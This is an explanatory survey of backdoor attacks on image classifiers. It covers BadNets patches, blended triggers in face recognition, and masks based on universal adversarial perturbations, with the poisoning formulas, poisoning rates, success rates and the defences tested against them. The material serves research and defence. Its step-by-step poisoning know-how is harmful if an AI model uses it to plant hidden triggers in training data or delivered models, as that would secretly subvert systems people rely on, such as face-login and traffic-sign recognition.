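# Backdoor attacks with hidden triggers and wrong labels: blending, universal perturbations, steganography and feature-space triggers

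## How mislabelled images plant a backdoor: the starting point in 2017

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that makes the model output a class chosen by an attacker whenever a picture carries a particular mark, called the trigger. On pictures without the trigger, the model gives the answers its owner expects, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan". Attackers usually plant the rule by adding the trigger to some of the training pictures and giving those pictures false labels. The first attacks of this kind on neural networks appeared in 2017 and used plainly visible triggers. Over the next few years, researchers made the triggers fainter and stranger, but many of their attacks still used false labels.

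### Learning from labelled pictures

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. To train it, someone collects a large set of pictures, each labelled with its class, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The loss measures how far the model's scores are from the labels, summed over the training set.

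This procedure does not depend on what a stop sign is. The loss falls only when the model's outputs agree better with the labels, so the model can use any pattern in the pixels that helps, whether or not a person would think it relevant. The trainer then runs the model on pictures from outside the training set and counts the correct answers. This held-out accuracy is often the main evidence a user has that a classifier works.

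### BadNets

Training a network takes so much computing that many users send the job to a cloud provider or download a finished model, and the provider may be dishonest. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied this risk in *BadNets*. The user normally fixes the network's design, so an attacker can't add a second network that detects the trigger and a final layer that overrides the normal answer. The attacker must instead find weights that make a single network both answer normally and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found such weights by poisoning the training set.

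Their simple test case was MNIST, a collection of small greyscale scans of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (another version used a small pattern of pixels). That corner is always dark in the genuine scans, so the mark could not occur by accident. They then gave the marked copies wrong labels, for example labelling every marked copy of a 1 as a 5. Here 1 is the source class, the image's true class, and 5 is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to output. They added the marked copies to the untouched images and trained a standard network, adjusting a few training settings where training did not converge.

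Without a backdoor, this network classifies 99.5% of digits correctly. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. The network failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of marked images. They also tried a harder rule, under which a marked 3 counts as a 4, a marked 4 as a 5, and so on. The network has to recognise the digit and shift the answer, and it did so on more than 99% of marked test images. Raising the share of marked images in the training set made the backdoor more reliable but increased the error on clean images. A share of 10% was enough for the backdoor to work.

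Gu and colleagues also attacked a street-sign detector, where mistakes are more dangerous. The system finds signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed limit or warning. They added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to the signs in some training pictures, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and labelled the stickered stop signs "speed limit". They trained one model per sticker. The models classified 90.3% (square), 94.2% (bomb) and 93.7% (flower) of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so only the bomb lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

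### Why the network picks up the patch

Suppose a training set contains many plain stop signs labelled "stop" and some stop signs that carry a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit". If the network learned to classify all red octagons as speed limits, the loss would fall on the stickered pictures but rise on the plain ones. It could memorise each stickered picture separately, but learning to respond to the sticker is much simpler. The sticker is the only feature that predicts the wrong label, since it appears in every poisoned picture and in no clean one. A few weights that respond to it and raise the "speed limit" score can therefore lower the loss on all the poisoned pictures without affecting the clean ones.

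The model learns the trigger mainly because the label is false. If the attacker had put stickers on real speed-limit signs and kept the correct labels, the model could have predicted the labels from the signs themselves and would have learned almost nothing from the stickers. The mismatch between what a poisoned image shows and its label is called label inconsistency. An attack that relabels triggered images from other classes is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image still looks like the class on its label, so the attacker needs another way to make the model learn the trigger.

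Classifiers learn accidental correlations in much the same way, such as a background that happens to appear with one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such correlations, treats a trigger as a spurious correlation that someone added on purpose. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues also describe the backdoor as a learned shortcut from trigger to target class that applies whatever else the image contains.

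The shortcut is visible inside the networks. In the digit models, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer (small grids of weights that scan the image for a local pattern) that appeared to detect only the mark. The street-sign models had no such filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, but their last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was present.

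A recent piece of theory explains why this costs so little accuracy, and what an attacker pays for a fainter trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), Seddik and Seddik solve a very small model exactly: one neuron, two classes, each class a Gaussian cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger) and relabels them. The poison shifts the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts, so the losses and gains cancel, and clean accuracy changes only by a term of order π². The price of success depends on the kind of learner:

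- If the model is purely linear, success depends on the product πα². The trigger strength the attacker needs then grows as π^(−1/2), and an attacker who wants to use a hundred times fewer poisoned points must make the trigger ten times stronger.
- If the model can adapt an internal feature to the data, as modern networks do, it builds a detector for the trigger, and success depends on πα⁴. The required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned points a hundredfold now calls for a trigger about 3.2 times stronger.

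The theory covers one neuron on Gaussian data, a much simpler setting than a street-sign detector, and the second result assumes that the feature points exactly at the trigger. Still, when the researchers trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning level. The trade-off matters for hidden triggers because a designer who makes a trigger invisible lowers α and has to compensate elsewhere.

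### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test images without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to match that of a model without the backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute it only on images from outside the target class, because a triggered image that already belongs to that class would count as a success even if the trigger did nothing.

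The poisoning rate measures how much of the whole training set the attacker has poisoned. Some papers give the share within a single class instead, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose a training set holds 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attacker stamps and relabels 2,500 images from the nine classes other than the target. The poisoning rate is 5%, but 7,500 images now carry the target label, and a third of them are poisoned.

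Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared the settings of earlier attack papers and found poisoning rates from 0.5% to 50%. Their experiments, with 11,120 backdoored models, suggested that the size of the trigger matters more than the poisoning rate. That fits the fourth power in the theory, although a trigger's size in pixels is not the same quantity as its strength in Seddik and Seddik's sense.

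The attack can work with far less poisoned data than the 10% used in the original digit experiment. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks under one protocol. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch reached a 100% success rate at poisoning rates of both 5% and 0.3%, the lower of which is 150 of 50,000 images. Clean accuracy at 0.3% was 94.7%, the same as for a model trained without poisoned images. On Imagenette, which has larger photographs, the success rate fell from 100% at a 5% poisoning rate to 86.7% at 0.3%.

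### Slipping in data or handing over a model

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process and delivers the finished model. Guo and colleagues call this full control. Such an attacker can poison the data and also change the loss function, the training settings or the weights. The user never sees the training set and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on held-out images.

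An attacker with partial control can only contribute data to a model that someone else trains, for example by leaving doctored pictures on the internet for a collector to pick up or by publishing a whole dataset on a public repository. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used toolkit for testing attacks and defences, makes the same distinction between "data poisoning" and "training controllable" attacks.

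Whether the false labels matter depends on which of the two situations holds. In the BadNets scenario, they stay on the attacker's own computers, where nobody else will look, so the attacker can relabel images as crudely as they like. Under partial control, the victim's staff can open the training set and find a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Guo and colleagues expect false labels to fail against anyone who inspects the data, unless the poisoned images are so few that they go unnoticed. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, turned the same point into an objection to the whole approach. Many later papers on invisible triggers are hard to judge without knowing which attacker they assume, because hiding the trigger from a human inspector is most useful when there is a training set to inspect, and the inspector can then see the false labels too.

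An attacker with full control can also alter the model itself, not just its training data. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the poisoned US street-sign model and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a model built without the backdoor. On stickered signs it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in weakened form. They then multiplied the weights leading into the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before handing the model over. Accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The user could not have prevented this by taking more care with the Swedish data.

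The distribution of pretrained networks was also not well secured at the time. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of them, Gu and colleagues found a model whose file did not match its published checksum. None of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch.

### Hidden from whom

Gu and colleagues called their backdoors "stealthy" because the backdoored models pass the usual accuracy test and have the same structure as models without a backdoor. The trigger itself can be easy to see, such as a yellow square on a stop sign. "Stealthy" has since taken on several meanings, and an attack can be stealthy in one sense but not in the others.

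A person who looks at a poisoned image may not notice the trigger, but even if the trigger is invisible, they can see that the label doesn't match the picture. Software can also check the training data, often by feeding each image to a trained network and comparing the internal representations. If poisoned and clean images with the same label form distinct groups there, the attack shows latent separation. Other software needs only the trained model, and looks for weights or neurons with unusual influence, or for one small change that makes the model assign every input to the same class.

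These kinds of concealment can conflict. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that each attack leaves in the image, in the internal representation and in the weights. Attacks that change the image less tended, if anything, to leave larger traces in the weights (a rank correlation of −0.28), and the size of the image change barely predicted the size of the trace in the representation (−0.09). No attack had the smallest trace in all three places. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that methods which examine the weights could undo attacks designed to hide in the image or the representation. They also note that invisible triggers can stand out more in the representation than a crude patch does, and conjecture that a trigger which changes few pixel values has to rely on a more influential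 internal feature. A backdoor that the model failed to learn also leaves few traces, so a small trace is weak evidence of concealment unless the attack also has a high success rate.

For the narrowest meaning, how much the picture changes, papers report similarity scores between the original and the triggered image.

The maximum pixel change, written ℓ∞, is the largest difference at any single pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. It does not depend on how many pixels change.

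SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows across the two images. Identical images score 1.

LPIPS passes two images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal features for each, so a lower score means the images are more alike. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced LPIPS, calibrated it on a large set of human similarity judgements, and criticised SSIM as too simple to capture how people see.

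Perceptual hashing (pHash) reduces an image to a short fingerprint that changes little under small edits. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018) uses a 64-bit fingerprint and calculates the similarity of two images as (1 − d/64) × 100%, where d is the number of bits that differ.

The scores can disagree about the same pair of attacks. Tajalli and colleagues give these figures on CIFAR-10 for the BadNets patch and for Blend, an attack, also from 2017, that fades a picture faintly over the whole image:

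| Score | BadNets patch | Blend | Which counts as closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum pixel change | 0.811 | 0.191 | Blend |
| SSIM | 0.956 | 0.784 | BadNets patch |
| LPIPS | 0.0044 | 0.0483 | BadNets patch |
| pHash similarity | 95.2 | 89.8 | BadNets patch |

The patch changes a few pixels drastically and leaves the rest untouched, so it counts as the subtler attack on three of the four scores, even though it is the one a viewer could point to. All four scores also require the clean original for comparison, but someone screening a training set has only the poisoned copy and its label.

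## Blending a faint pattern into the image, 2017

Anyone who looked through the BadNets training pictures could have seen yellow squares on stop signs. Chen, Liu, Li and colleagues tried to make the trigger hard to notice. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (December 2017), they laid a second, nearly transparent picture over the whole of each poisoned photo. Later papers call the attack Blend or Blended.

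The attacker does not know the design of the victim's network or the contents of its training set, and can add only a small number of photos to that set.

The running example is a face-recognition system that decides who may log in. The attacker picks an enrolled person as the target, then adds to the training data photos of other people that contain the trigger and are labeled with the target's name. When the attacker later presents a face with the trigger, the system accepts it as the target.

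### The formula

Let x be the original photo, k the pattern, and α the blend ratio, a number between 0 and 1. The poisoned photo is

x' = αk + (1 − α)x

and the attacker applies this to every pixel. (This α is a mixing weight. In Seddik and Seddik's model the same letter stood for a distance, though both measure how strong the trigger is.)

Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in the photo and 50 in the pattern, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). At α = 0.2 the blended value is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170, which is visibly darker. At α = 0.02 it is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 200 = 197, a change too small to notice.

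The formula can also be written as x' = x + α(k − x). Each pixel changes by α times the gap between pattern and photo, so, as Abad and colleagues point out, no pixel can change by more than α times the full range. On a 0–255 scale, the limit is 51 levels at α = 0.2 and about 5 at α = 0.02. Tajalli and colleagues measured a maximum pixel change of 0.191 for Blend, as expected for α = 0.2.

The photo's contribution to the sum differs from one poisoned image to the next, but the pattern's contribution, αk, is always the same, so the network can learn it. At α = 0.02, each value in the image carries very little of the pattern, but even the small face images in these experiments have 7,755 values, and a network can add up the weak evidence from all of them.

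Chen and colleagues tried two patterns, a cartoon of Hello Kitty and an image of random noise with pixel values from 0 to 255. At the same ratio, the noise is much harder to notice. At α = 0.2, they could clearly see the cartoon as a watermark on the face but still had difficulty seeing the noise. They relied on their own judgment, and only later work ran tests with human viewers.

### Two blend ratios

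The attacker can use different ratios in training and at test time. The poisoned training photos sit in someone else's dataset, where people may look at them, so a low ratio is safer. At test time the attacker submits a photo to an automatic system, perhaps with no person watching, and can use a much stronger pattern.

This helps only because a network that has learned the faint pattern also responds to the strong one. Success rose steadily with the test ratio in every setting that Chen and colleagues tried, and the poisoned networks always predicted the target when shown the pattern alone, with no face behind it (α = 1). A plausible reason is that a filter tuned to a pattern responds more strongly as the pattern's contrast rises, so a network that has learned to react to the pattern at 0.02 gets ten times as much signal at 0.2.

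### The experiments on faces

The photos came from the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, which consists of frames from YouTube videos, cropped and aligned on the face and labelled with the person's name. Dropping everyone with fewer than 100 images left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. The researchers split these into separate sets for training, making poisoned photos and testing, so the attacker never used a photo from the victim's training set.

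Most of the experiments attacked DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network trained from scratch. Some people had far more photos than others, so each pass through the data (an epoch) sampled 90 photos per person, 115,470 in all. The poison counts in the paper, such as 115 and 577, are about 0.1% and 0.5% of that number. 115 photos is about 0.02% of the 600,000 images.

For each attack they took random faces from the attacker's set, blended the pattern into them and gave them all the name of one randomly chosen target. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the target's name with a probability above 0.85, the kind of threshold that a login system would use. These are their success rates, in per cent, for six pairs of ratios:

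| Pattern | Ratio in training | Ratio at test | 115 poisoned photos | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.26 | 48.03 | 92.96 | 94.01 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00 | 91.79 | 99.89 | 99.92 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 0.2 | 75.44 | 95.70 | 99.61 | 99.99 |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.83 | 5.06 | 6.80 | 14.17 |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74 | 74.70 | 75.02 | 93.15 |
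| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43 | 99.92 | 99.97 | 100 |

In the second row, the cartoon is blended in at a ratio of 0.02, which changes no pixel by more than about five levels. Training on 115 such photos was enough for an 83% success rate when the attacker raised the ratio to 0.2 at test time.

The attack with the noise pattern works much better when the pattern is stronger at test time than in training. With 115 photos at a training ratio of 0.2, the success rate was 97.43% at a test ratio of 0.5, 53.74% at 0.2, and 1.83% at 0.1. At 0.5, the submitted image is half face and half static, so the trigger is plain to anyone who sees the image at login, even though it is well hidden in the training set.

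A fainter training pattern also requires more poisoned photos. When the researchers halved the training ratio for the noise to 0.1, the success rate with 115 photos and a test ratio of 0.5 fell from 97.43% to 68.88%, and they needed 230 photos to get back to 96.74%. Seddik and Seddik later derived this trade-off between the strength of the pattern and the quantity of poison for their one-neuron model. With enough poison, though, training on the fainter pattern can produce a more sensitive backdoor. With 1,154 photos, a network trained on noise at 0.1 responded to noise at 0.1 in 44.90% of cases, compared with 14.17% for a network trained at 0.2.

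The poisoned networks remained accurate. A clean DeepID classified 97.83% of test photos correctly, compared with 97.26% for one poisoned with 115 photos that had the Hello Kitty pattern blended in at 0.02. Accuracy fell the most, to 95.59%, with 1,154 photos at 0.02, perhaps because such a faint pattern is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between photos. The researchers also tested the poisoned networks with patterns other than the one used for poisoning, and none caused a network to identify someone as the target.

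They also ran a simpler attack that uses a single photo of one person as the trigger. They made five copies of the photo with slight random noise (up to five levels per pixel) and labelled them with the target's name. In all ten repetitions, the network accepted the original photo and 20 new noisy copies as the target. This attack needs very few poisoned images, but it works only with that one photo, whereas a blended pattern works on any face.

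### Glasses as the trigger

Blending a cartoon over a whole image requires digital access to that image, so someone standing in front of a camera can't do it. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a trigger that a person can wear. In what they call accessory injection, the attacker pastes a picture of glasses onto the face, replacing the pixels under the glasses and leaving all others unchanged. They used black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses, in several sizes.

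With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned photos were enough for a success rate of around 90%. The abstract's claim that "around 50" poisoned samples give more than 90% success refers to these glasses experiments. For full-image blending on DeepID, the smallest number of poisoned photos in the paper is 115.

Glasses on a face are not unusual, but pasted-on glasses are easy to see in the training photos. The third method, blended accessory injection, hides them by applying the blending formula only to the pixels under the glasses. The training photos use α = 0.2, and at test time α = 1, so the attacker wears the glasses. Using two ratios makes the most practical sense with this method, because the full-strength trigger is an everyday object.

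The attack's success depended heavily on the shape of the glasses. With large or medium purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned photos were enough for a success rate above 90%. With large black frames, 57 photos gave 7.25%, and with medium black frames, 115 photos gave 22.13%. The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned photos to reach the same level, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because thin frames cover less of the face. Every version passed 90% with 577 photos.

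The researchers then tested real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, for a total of 50 photos. For each friend and pair, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photos of the other four friends wearing that pair, plus up to 180 digitally edited photos. They then tried to log in with the remaining friend, whose face the network had never seen.

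Results varied from person to person. With the sunglasses, two of the five friends succeeded on every photo after only 40 poisoned photos, while the other three did not reach 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well. After 80 poisoned photos, every friend had a success rate of at least 20%. The researchers consider that a serious threat, and it is one for a system that allows repeated attempts. Five people and two pairs of glasses are too few to estimate how often the attack would work with strangers.

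### The defences they tried

Chen and colleagues tested three ways in which a victim might protect the system, and none of them was reliable.

One way to look for the attack is to count the photos under each name, since the attack adds photos under the target's name. The clean dataset was already very uneven, so an extra hundred photos under one name didn't stand out.

They also tried a search for outliers. They averaged all the training images into one mean image, measured how far each photo lay from it and deleted the 5% that lay furthest away. This removed none of the poisoned photos. They ran the test only on the single-photo attack and on the blended glasses, but a little algebra suggests that faint full-image blending would have passed too. A blended photo is a weighted average of photo and pattern, so its distance from the mean image is at most

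(1 − α) × (distance of the photo) + α × (distance of the pattern).

Blending can therefore move a photo further from the mean only if the pattern is further from the mean than the photo is. The increase is at most α times the difference between the two distances, which is very small at α = 0.02.

The remaining defence is to start from a network that someone has already trained on clean data. The researchers took VGG-Face, a 38-layer network trained on 2.6 million photos of celebrities, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. Its effect depended on the trigger:

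- Hello Kitty at 0.05 in training and 0.2 at test now needed 1,154 photos for a success rate of 92.70%. On DeepID, 230 photos had given 95.70%.
- The blended purple sunglasses needed 1,154 photos for 95.12%, against 57 for more than 90% on DeepID.
- Random noise at 0.2 and 0.5 became much easier. Eleven photos gave 99.86%.

The last layer can use only the features fixed in pretraining. Pretraining on clean celebrity photos seems to have produced features that respond weakly to a faint cartoon and strongly to static, which helps an attacker who picks the right pattern. In the tests with real glasses, VGG-Face was about as vulnerable as DeepID.

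### The wrong names

None of these defences checks whether the face in a photo matches the name attached to it, though a mismatch is the easiest sign of the attack to detect.

The dataset has about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, an average of about 468 each. If the attacker adds 115 photos of other people under an average person's name, about a fifth of the 583 photos under that name show the wrong face. The true share in the training set would be a little higher, because the researchers set some photos aside for testing and for making the poison. For a target with only 100 photos of their own, more than half the photos under their name would show the wrong face.

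| Attack on DeepID | Poisoned photos | Share of an average target's photos that show someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Single photo as trigger | 5 | about 1% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 57 | about 11% |
| Hello Kitty (0.02, then 0.2), 83% success | 115 | about 20% |
| Hello Kitty (0.02, then 0.2), 99.9% success | 577 | about 55% |

Lowering the blend ratio doesn't help the attacker here, because it leaves the wrong face clearer.

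An inspector who checks 1,000 photos at random from the whole dataset has only about a 17% chance of coming across any of the 115 poisoned photos, but one who opens ten photos from the target's folder has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one wrong face. Nobody knows in advance which folder to open, but checking ten photos from each of the 1,283 people means looking at under 13,000 photos, which takes a few hours at a second each. Mislabeled faces are harder to spot than mislabeled road signs because it isn't always obvious that two photos show different strangers, though a photo of a young woman under an old man's name would still be hard to miss.

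### Blending as a standard test attack

Researchers now routinely test new defences against Blend, usually on small photographs of objects rather than in the original setting of face recognition. *BackdoorBench* includes it among 20 attacks that its developers ran against 32 defences. The toolkit's *attack.Blended* page lists separate settings for the blend ratio in training and at test, which was the central idea of the 2017 paper, but many recent experiments use the same ratio for both.

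Settings differ a good deal between papers. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) both blend at 0.1 and replace the cartoon with random noise on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses the same name for a 3 × 3 white patch in the corner, blended at 0.2.

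| Work | Pattern | Blend ratio | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, faces | Hello Kitty or noise, whole image | 0.02 to 0.2 in training, 0.1 to 0.5 at test | about 0.02% to 0.2% |
| Abad and colleagues | Hello Kitty, whole image | 0.2 | 5% and 10% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Hello Kitty or noise, whole image | 0.1 | 5% |
| *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* | 3 × 3 corner patch | 0.2 | 5% to 50%, at random |

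On a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, the patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels and the cartoon covers all of them, which affects what the network has to learn. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined networks that cut an image into squares and at first process each square separately. Such a network has to detect a different piece of the cartoon in each square. The researchers could remove the backdoor from almost all their models by deleting a single direction from the weights. The exception was Blend on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes.

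Reported results also differ. Abad and colleagues got success rates between 81% and 91% with settings they describe as common and a poisoning rate of 10%. Zhao and Wressnegger blended more faintly and poisoned half as many images, yet got at least 95% on undefended networks. One likely reason is that Abad and colleagues started from networks pretrained on other photographs and fine-tuned them for at most 20 epochs. Similarity scores differ as well, with Tajalli and colleagues reporting an SSIM of 0.784 for Blend on CIFAR-10 and Abad and colleagues reporting 0.495.

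*BackdoorBench* classes Blend as an invisible trigger. That description suits the cartoon at a ratio of 0.02, but at 0.2, the ratio Abad and colleagues use, the attack's inventors could clearly see the cartoon as a watermark. A defence that stops Blend at 0.2 has therefore been tested against a fairly strong pattern, and may do worse against a faint one.

The poisoning rates are also far higher than in 2017. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses 10% by default, and Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, list 7% as the minimum at which Blend passes 90% success. That figure is probably too high, because they also list 7% for the BadNets patch, which gave Tajalli and colleagues 100% success at 0.3%. Even so, blending at about the 2017 rate worked far less well on CIFAR-10. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that ten blended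 images among the dataset's 50,000, or 0.02%, gave a success rate of 11% to 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for networks that had never seen the pattern. The 115 face photos that gave 83% in 2017 were about the same overall rate.

The size of the target class may explain much of the difference. The 115 photos made up a fifth of the pictures under the target's name, whereas ten images added to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 make up only 0.2%. At the 7% that Feng and colleagues list, 3,500 poisoned images would form up to 41% of the target class. That is about twice the share in the face experiment, although the overall poisoning rate is several hundred times higher. The datasets, networks and blend ratios also differ, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to be careful with the claim that poisoning 0.02% of the data is enough.

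Recent defences work well against standard Blend. Zhao and Wressnegger train on the images a network stays uncertain about longest, since networks quickly become confident about poisoned ones. This cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.77%. Two of the five older defences they tested for comparison also got below 1%, while two others left average success rates of 35% and 47%, with wide variation between runs. The two that got below 1% failed against Adaptive Blend, a variant designed to keep poisoned and clean images from separating in the network's latent space, leaving success rates of 96% and 75%.

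Repairing a network after training is less certain to work. After Abad and colleagues used two repair methods on a network with a Blend backdoor, the Hello Kitty trigger succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. They then computed a new change for each image that pushed the network's internal features in the same direction as the old trigger had. These changes still produced the target class in 87% and 79% of cases. Some of that may be due to a weakness to computed perturbations that networks without a backdoor also have.

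Chen and colleagues chose their patterns, a cartoon and static, without using any network. Feng and colleagues kept the blending formula but used an algorithm to adjust the pattern on the attacker's own network before the attack. With false labels and 0.01% of the training images poisoned (five images on CIFAR-10), their attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on every convolutional network they tried, but accuracy on clean Tiny-ImageNet photos fell by up to 7.6 percentage points.

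## Faint pixel masks and universal adversarial perturbations, 2018

The cartoon and the static that Chen and colleagues blended into faces did not depend on the classifier they wanted to fool. In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (August 2018), Cong Liao, Haoti Zhong and three colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tested whether a trigger computed with a neural network works better than a plain grid of dots. A conference version followed in March 2020, with Zhong as first author.

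Both triggers are masks, meaning arrays of small numbers that the attacker adds to an image's pixel values:

x' = x + v

Unlike a blended pattern, a mask v changes every image by the same amounts, except where a pixel would leave the range from 0 to 255. In the main experiments no entry of the mask exceeded 10, about 4% of that range, whereas blending at a ratio of 0.2 can change a pixel by up to 51.

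### The static mask

To make the simpler trigger, the attacker divides the image into small square blocks, picks one position within a block at random, and raises the pixel at that position in every block by the same constant. In Liao and colleagues' example, the blocks are 2 × 2 pixels and the top-left pixel of each is raised by 10 levels. This changes 256 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image.

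They chose a repeated grid because the network's filters can detect the same local pattern everywhere in the image. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, ten images of a 0, each labelled 2 and with the grid's pixels raised by the smallest possible step, gave a success rate of nearly 100% with no loss of accuracy. The researchers attributed this to the clean backgrounds of the scans, which also helped the single bright pixel in BadNets. The static mask was less reliable on photographs, which vary much more from pixel to pixel.

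### One small change for many images

The second trigger builds on a discovery about ordinary, untampered networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small change that would make a classifier mislabel most images. Researchers already knew how to compute a tiny change that fools a classifier on one particular image, but they had to compute a new one for each image. A universal perturbation v must satisfy two conditions instead:

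- its size stays within a limit ξ, for example no pixel value changing by more than 10;
- for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images, the classifier's label for x + v differs from its label for x.

To find one, they started with v = 0 and went through a set of images one by one. Whenever v failed to change an image's label, they computed the smallest extra perturbation that would, added it to v and cut the result back to the limit. They repeated the pass until v changed the labels of enough images.

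Perturbations computed from 10,000 images with a limit of 10 changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 unseen photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Even with 500 images, fewer than one for each of the dataset's 1,000 classes, the perturbations fooled one network on more than 30% of unseen photographs. They also carried over between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels given by each of the other five.

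An attacker who wants a backdoor can't use this algorithm unchanged, because it doesn't let them choose which wrong label the model outputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the model assigned most perturbed images to a few "dominant" classes, which had not been chosen in advance.

### Aiming the perturbation at a target class

Liao and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm to use only images from one source class and to move toward the boundary of one target class at every step. They call the result a targeted adaptive mask.

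The calculation for a single step is easiest to follow in an image of two pixels, with a classifier whose scores change in straight lines. Let g be the target class's score minus the source class's score, so that the classifier outputs the target only when g is above 0. Suppose g is −10 for the first image. Suppose also that raising the first pixel by one level adds 3 to g and raising the second adds 4, which makes the gradient w = (3, 4). The shortest move to g = 0 runs in the direction of w:

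r = (|g| / ‖w‖²) · w = (10 / 25) · (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)

Here ‖w‖² is 3² + 4² = 25. The move closes the gap exactly, since 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10.

If no entry of the mask may exceed 1.5, clipping turns (1.2, 1.6) into (1.2, 1.5), which leaves g at −0.4, just short of the boundary.

The algorithm then takes the next image of the source class and adds the current mask to it. If that image started at g = −12, the mask brings it to −2.4. The extra step is (2.4 / 25) · (3, 4), or about (0.29, 0.38), and after adding and clipping, the mask becomes about (1.49, 1.5). This new mask moves the first image over the boundary, to about +0.46, but leaves the second at about −1.5. Further passes can't help the second image much, because the strongest mask within the limit, (1.5, 1.5), adds 10.5 to g, and reaching the boundary takes 12.

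In a real network the gradient changes as the image moves, so the algorithm takes several small steps per image and recomputes w each time. The gradients also differ from image to image, and the mask ends up as a compromise between them. The paper prints the step as |g| / ‖w‖², without the factor w. In the example that would be the single number 0.4, which has no direction, and adding it to both pixels would move g only from −10 to −7.2. The paper evidently omits the factor by mistake, because the accompanying text describes the shortest move to the boundary.

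The algorithm stops after a fixed number of passes, whether or not the images have crossed into the target class. For a backdoor, they only need to come close, because training with false labels then teaches the network to associate the mask with that class. Without poisoning, the mask rarely works at this strength. When Liao and colleagues added adaptive masks to test images and gave them to networks without a backdoor, the networks assigned 1.6% of the images to the target class at a limit of 10, 28.38% at 20 and 74.68% at 30. The rate passed 90% only at a limit of 40, where the mask is easy to see.

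### The traffic-sign experiments

The main tests used 32 × 32 pixel colour images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The researchers added rotated, shifted and rescaled copies, bringing the collection to 247,884 images. They kept 12,630 for testing and divided the rest into a large set of 211,734 and a small one of 23,520.

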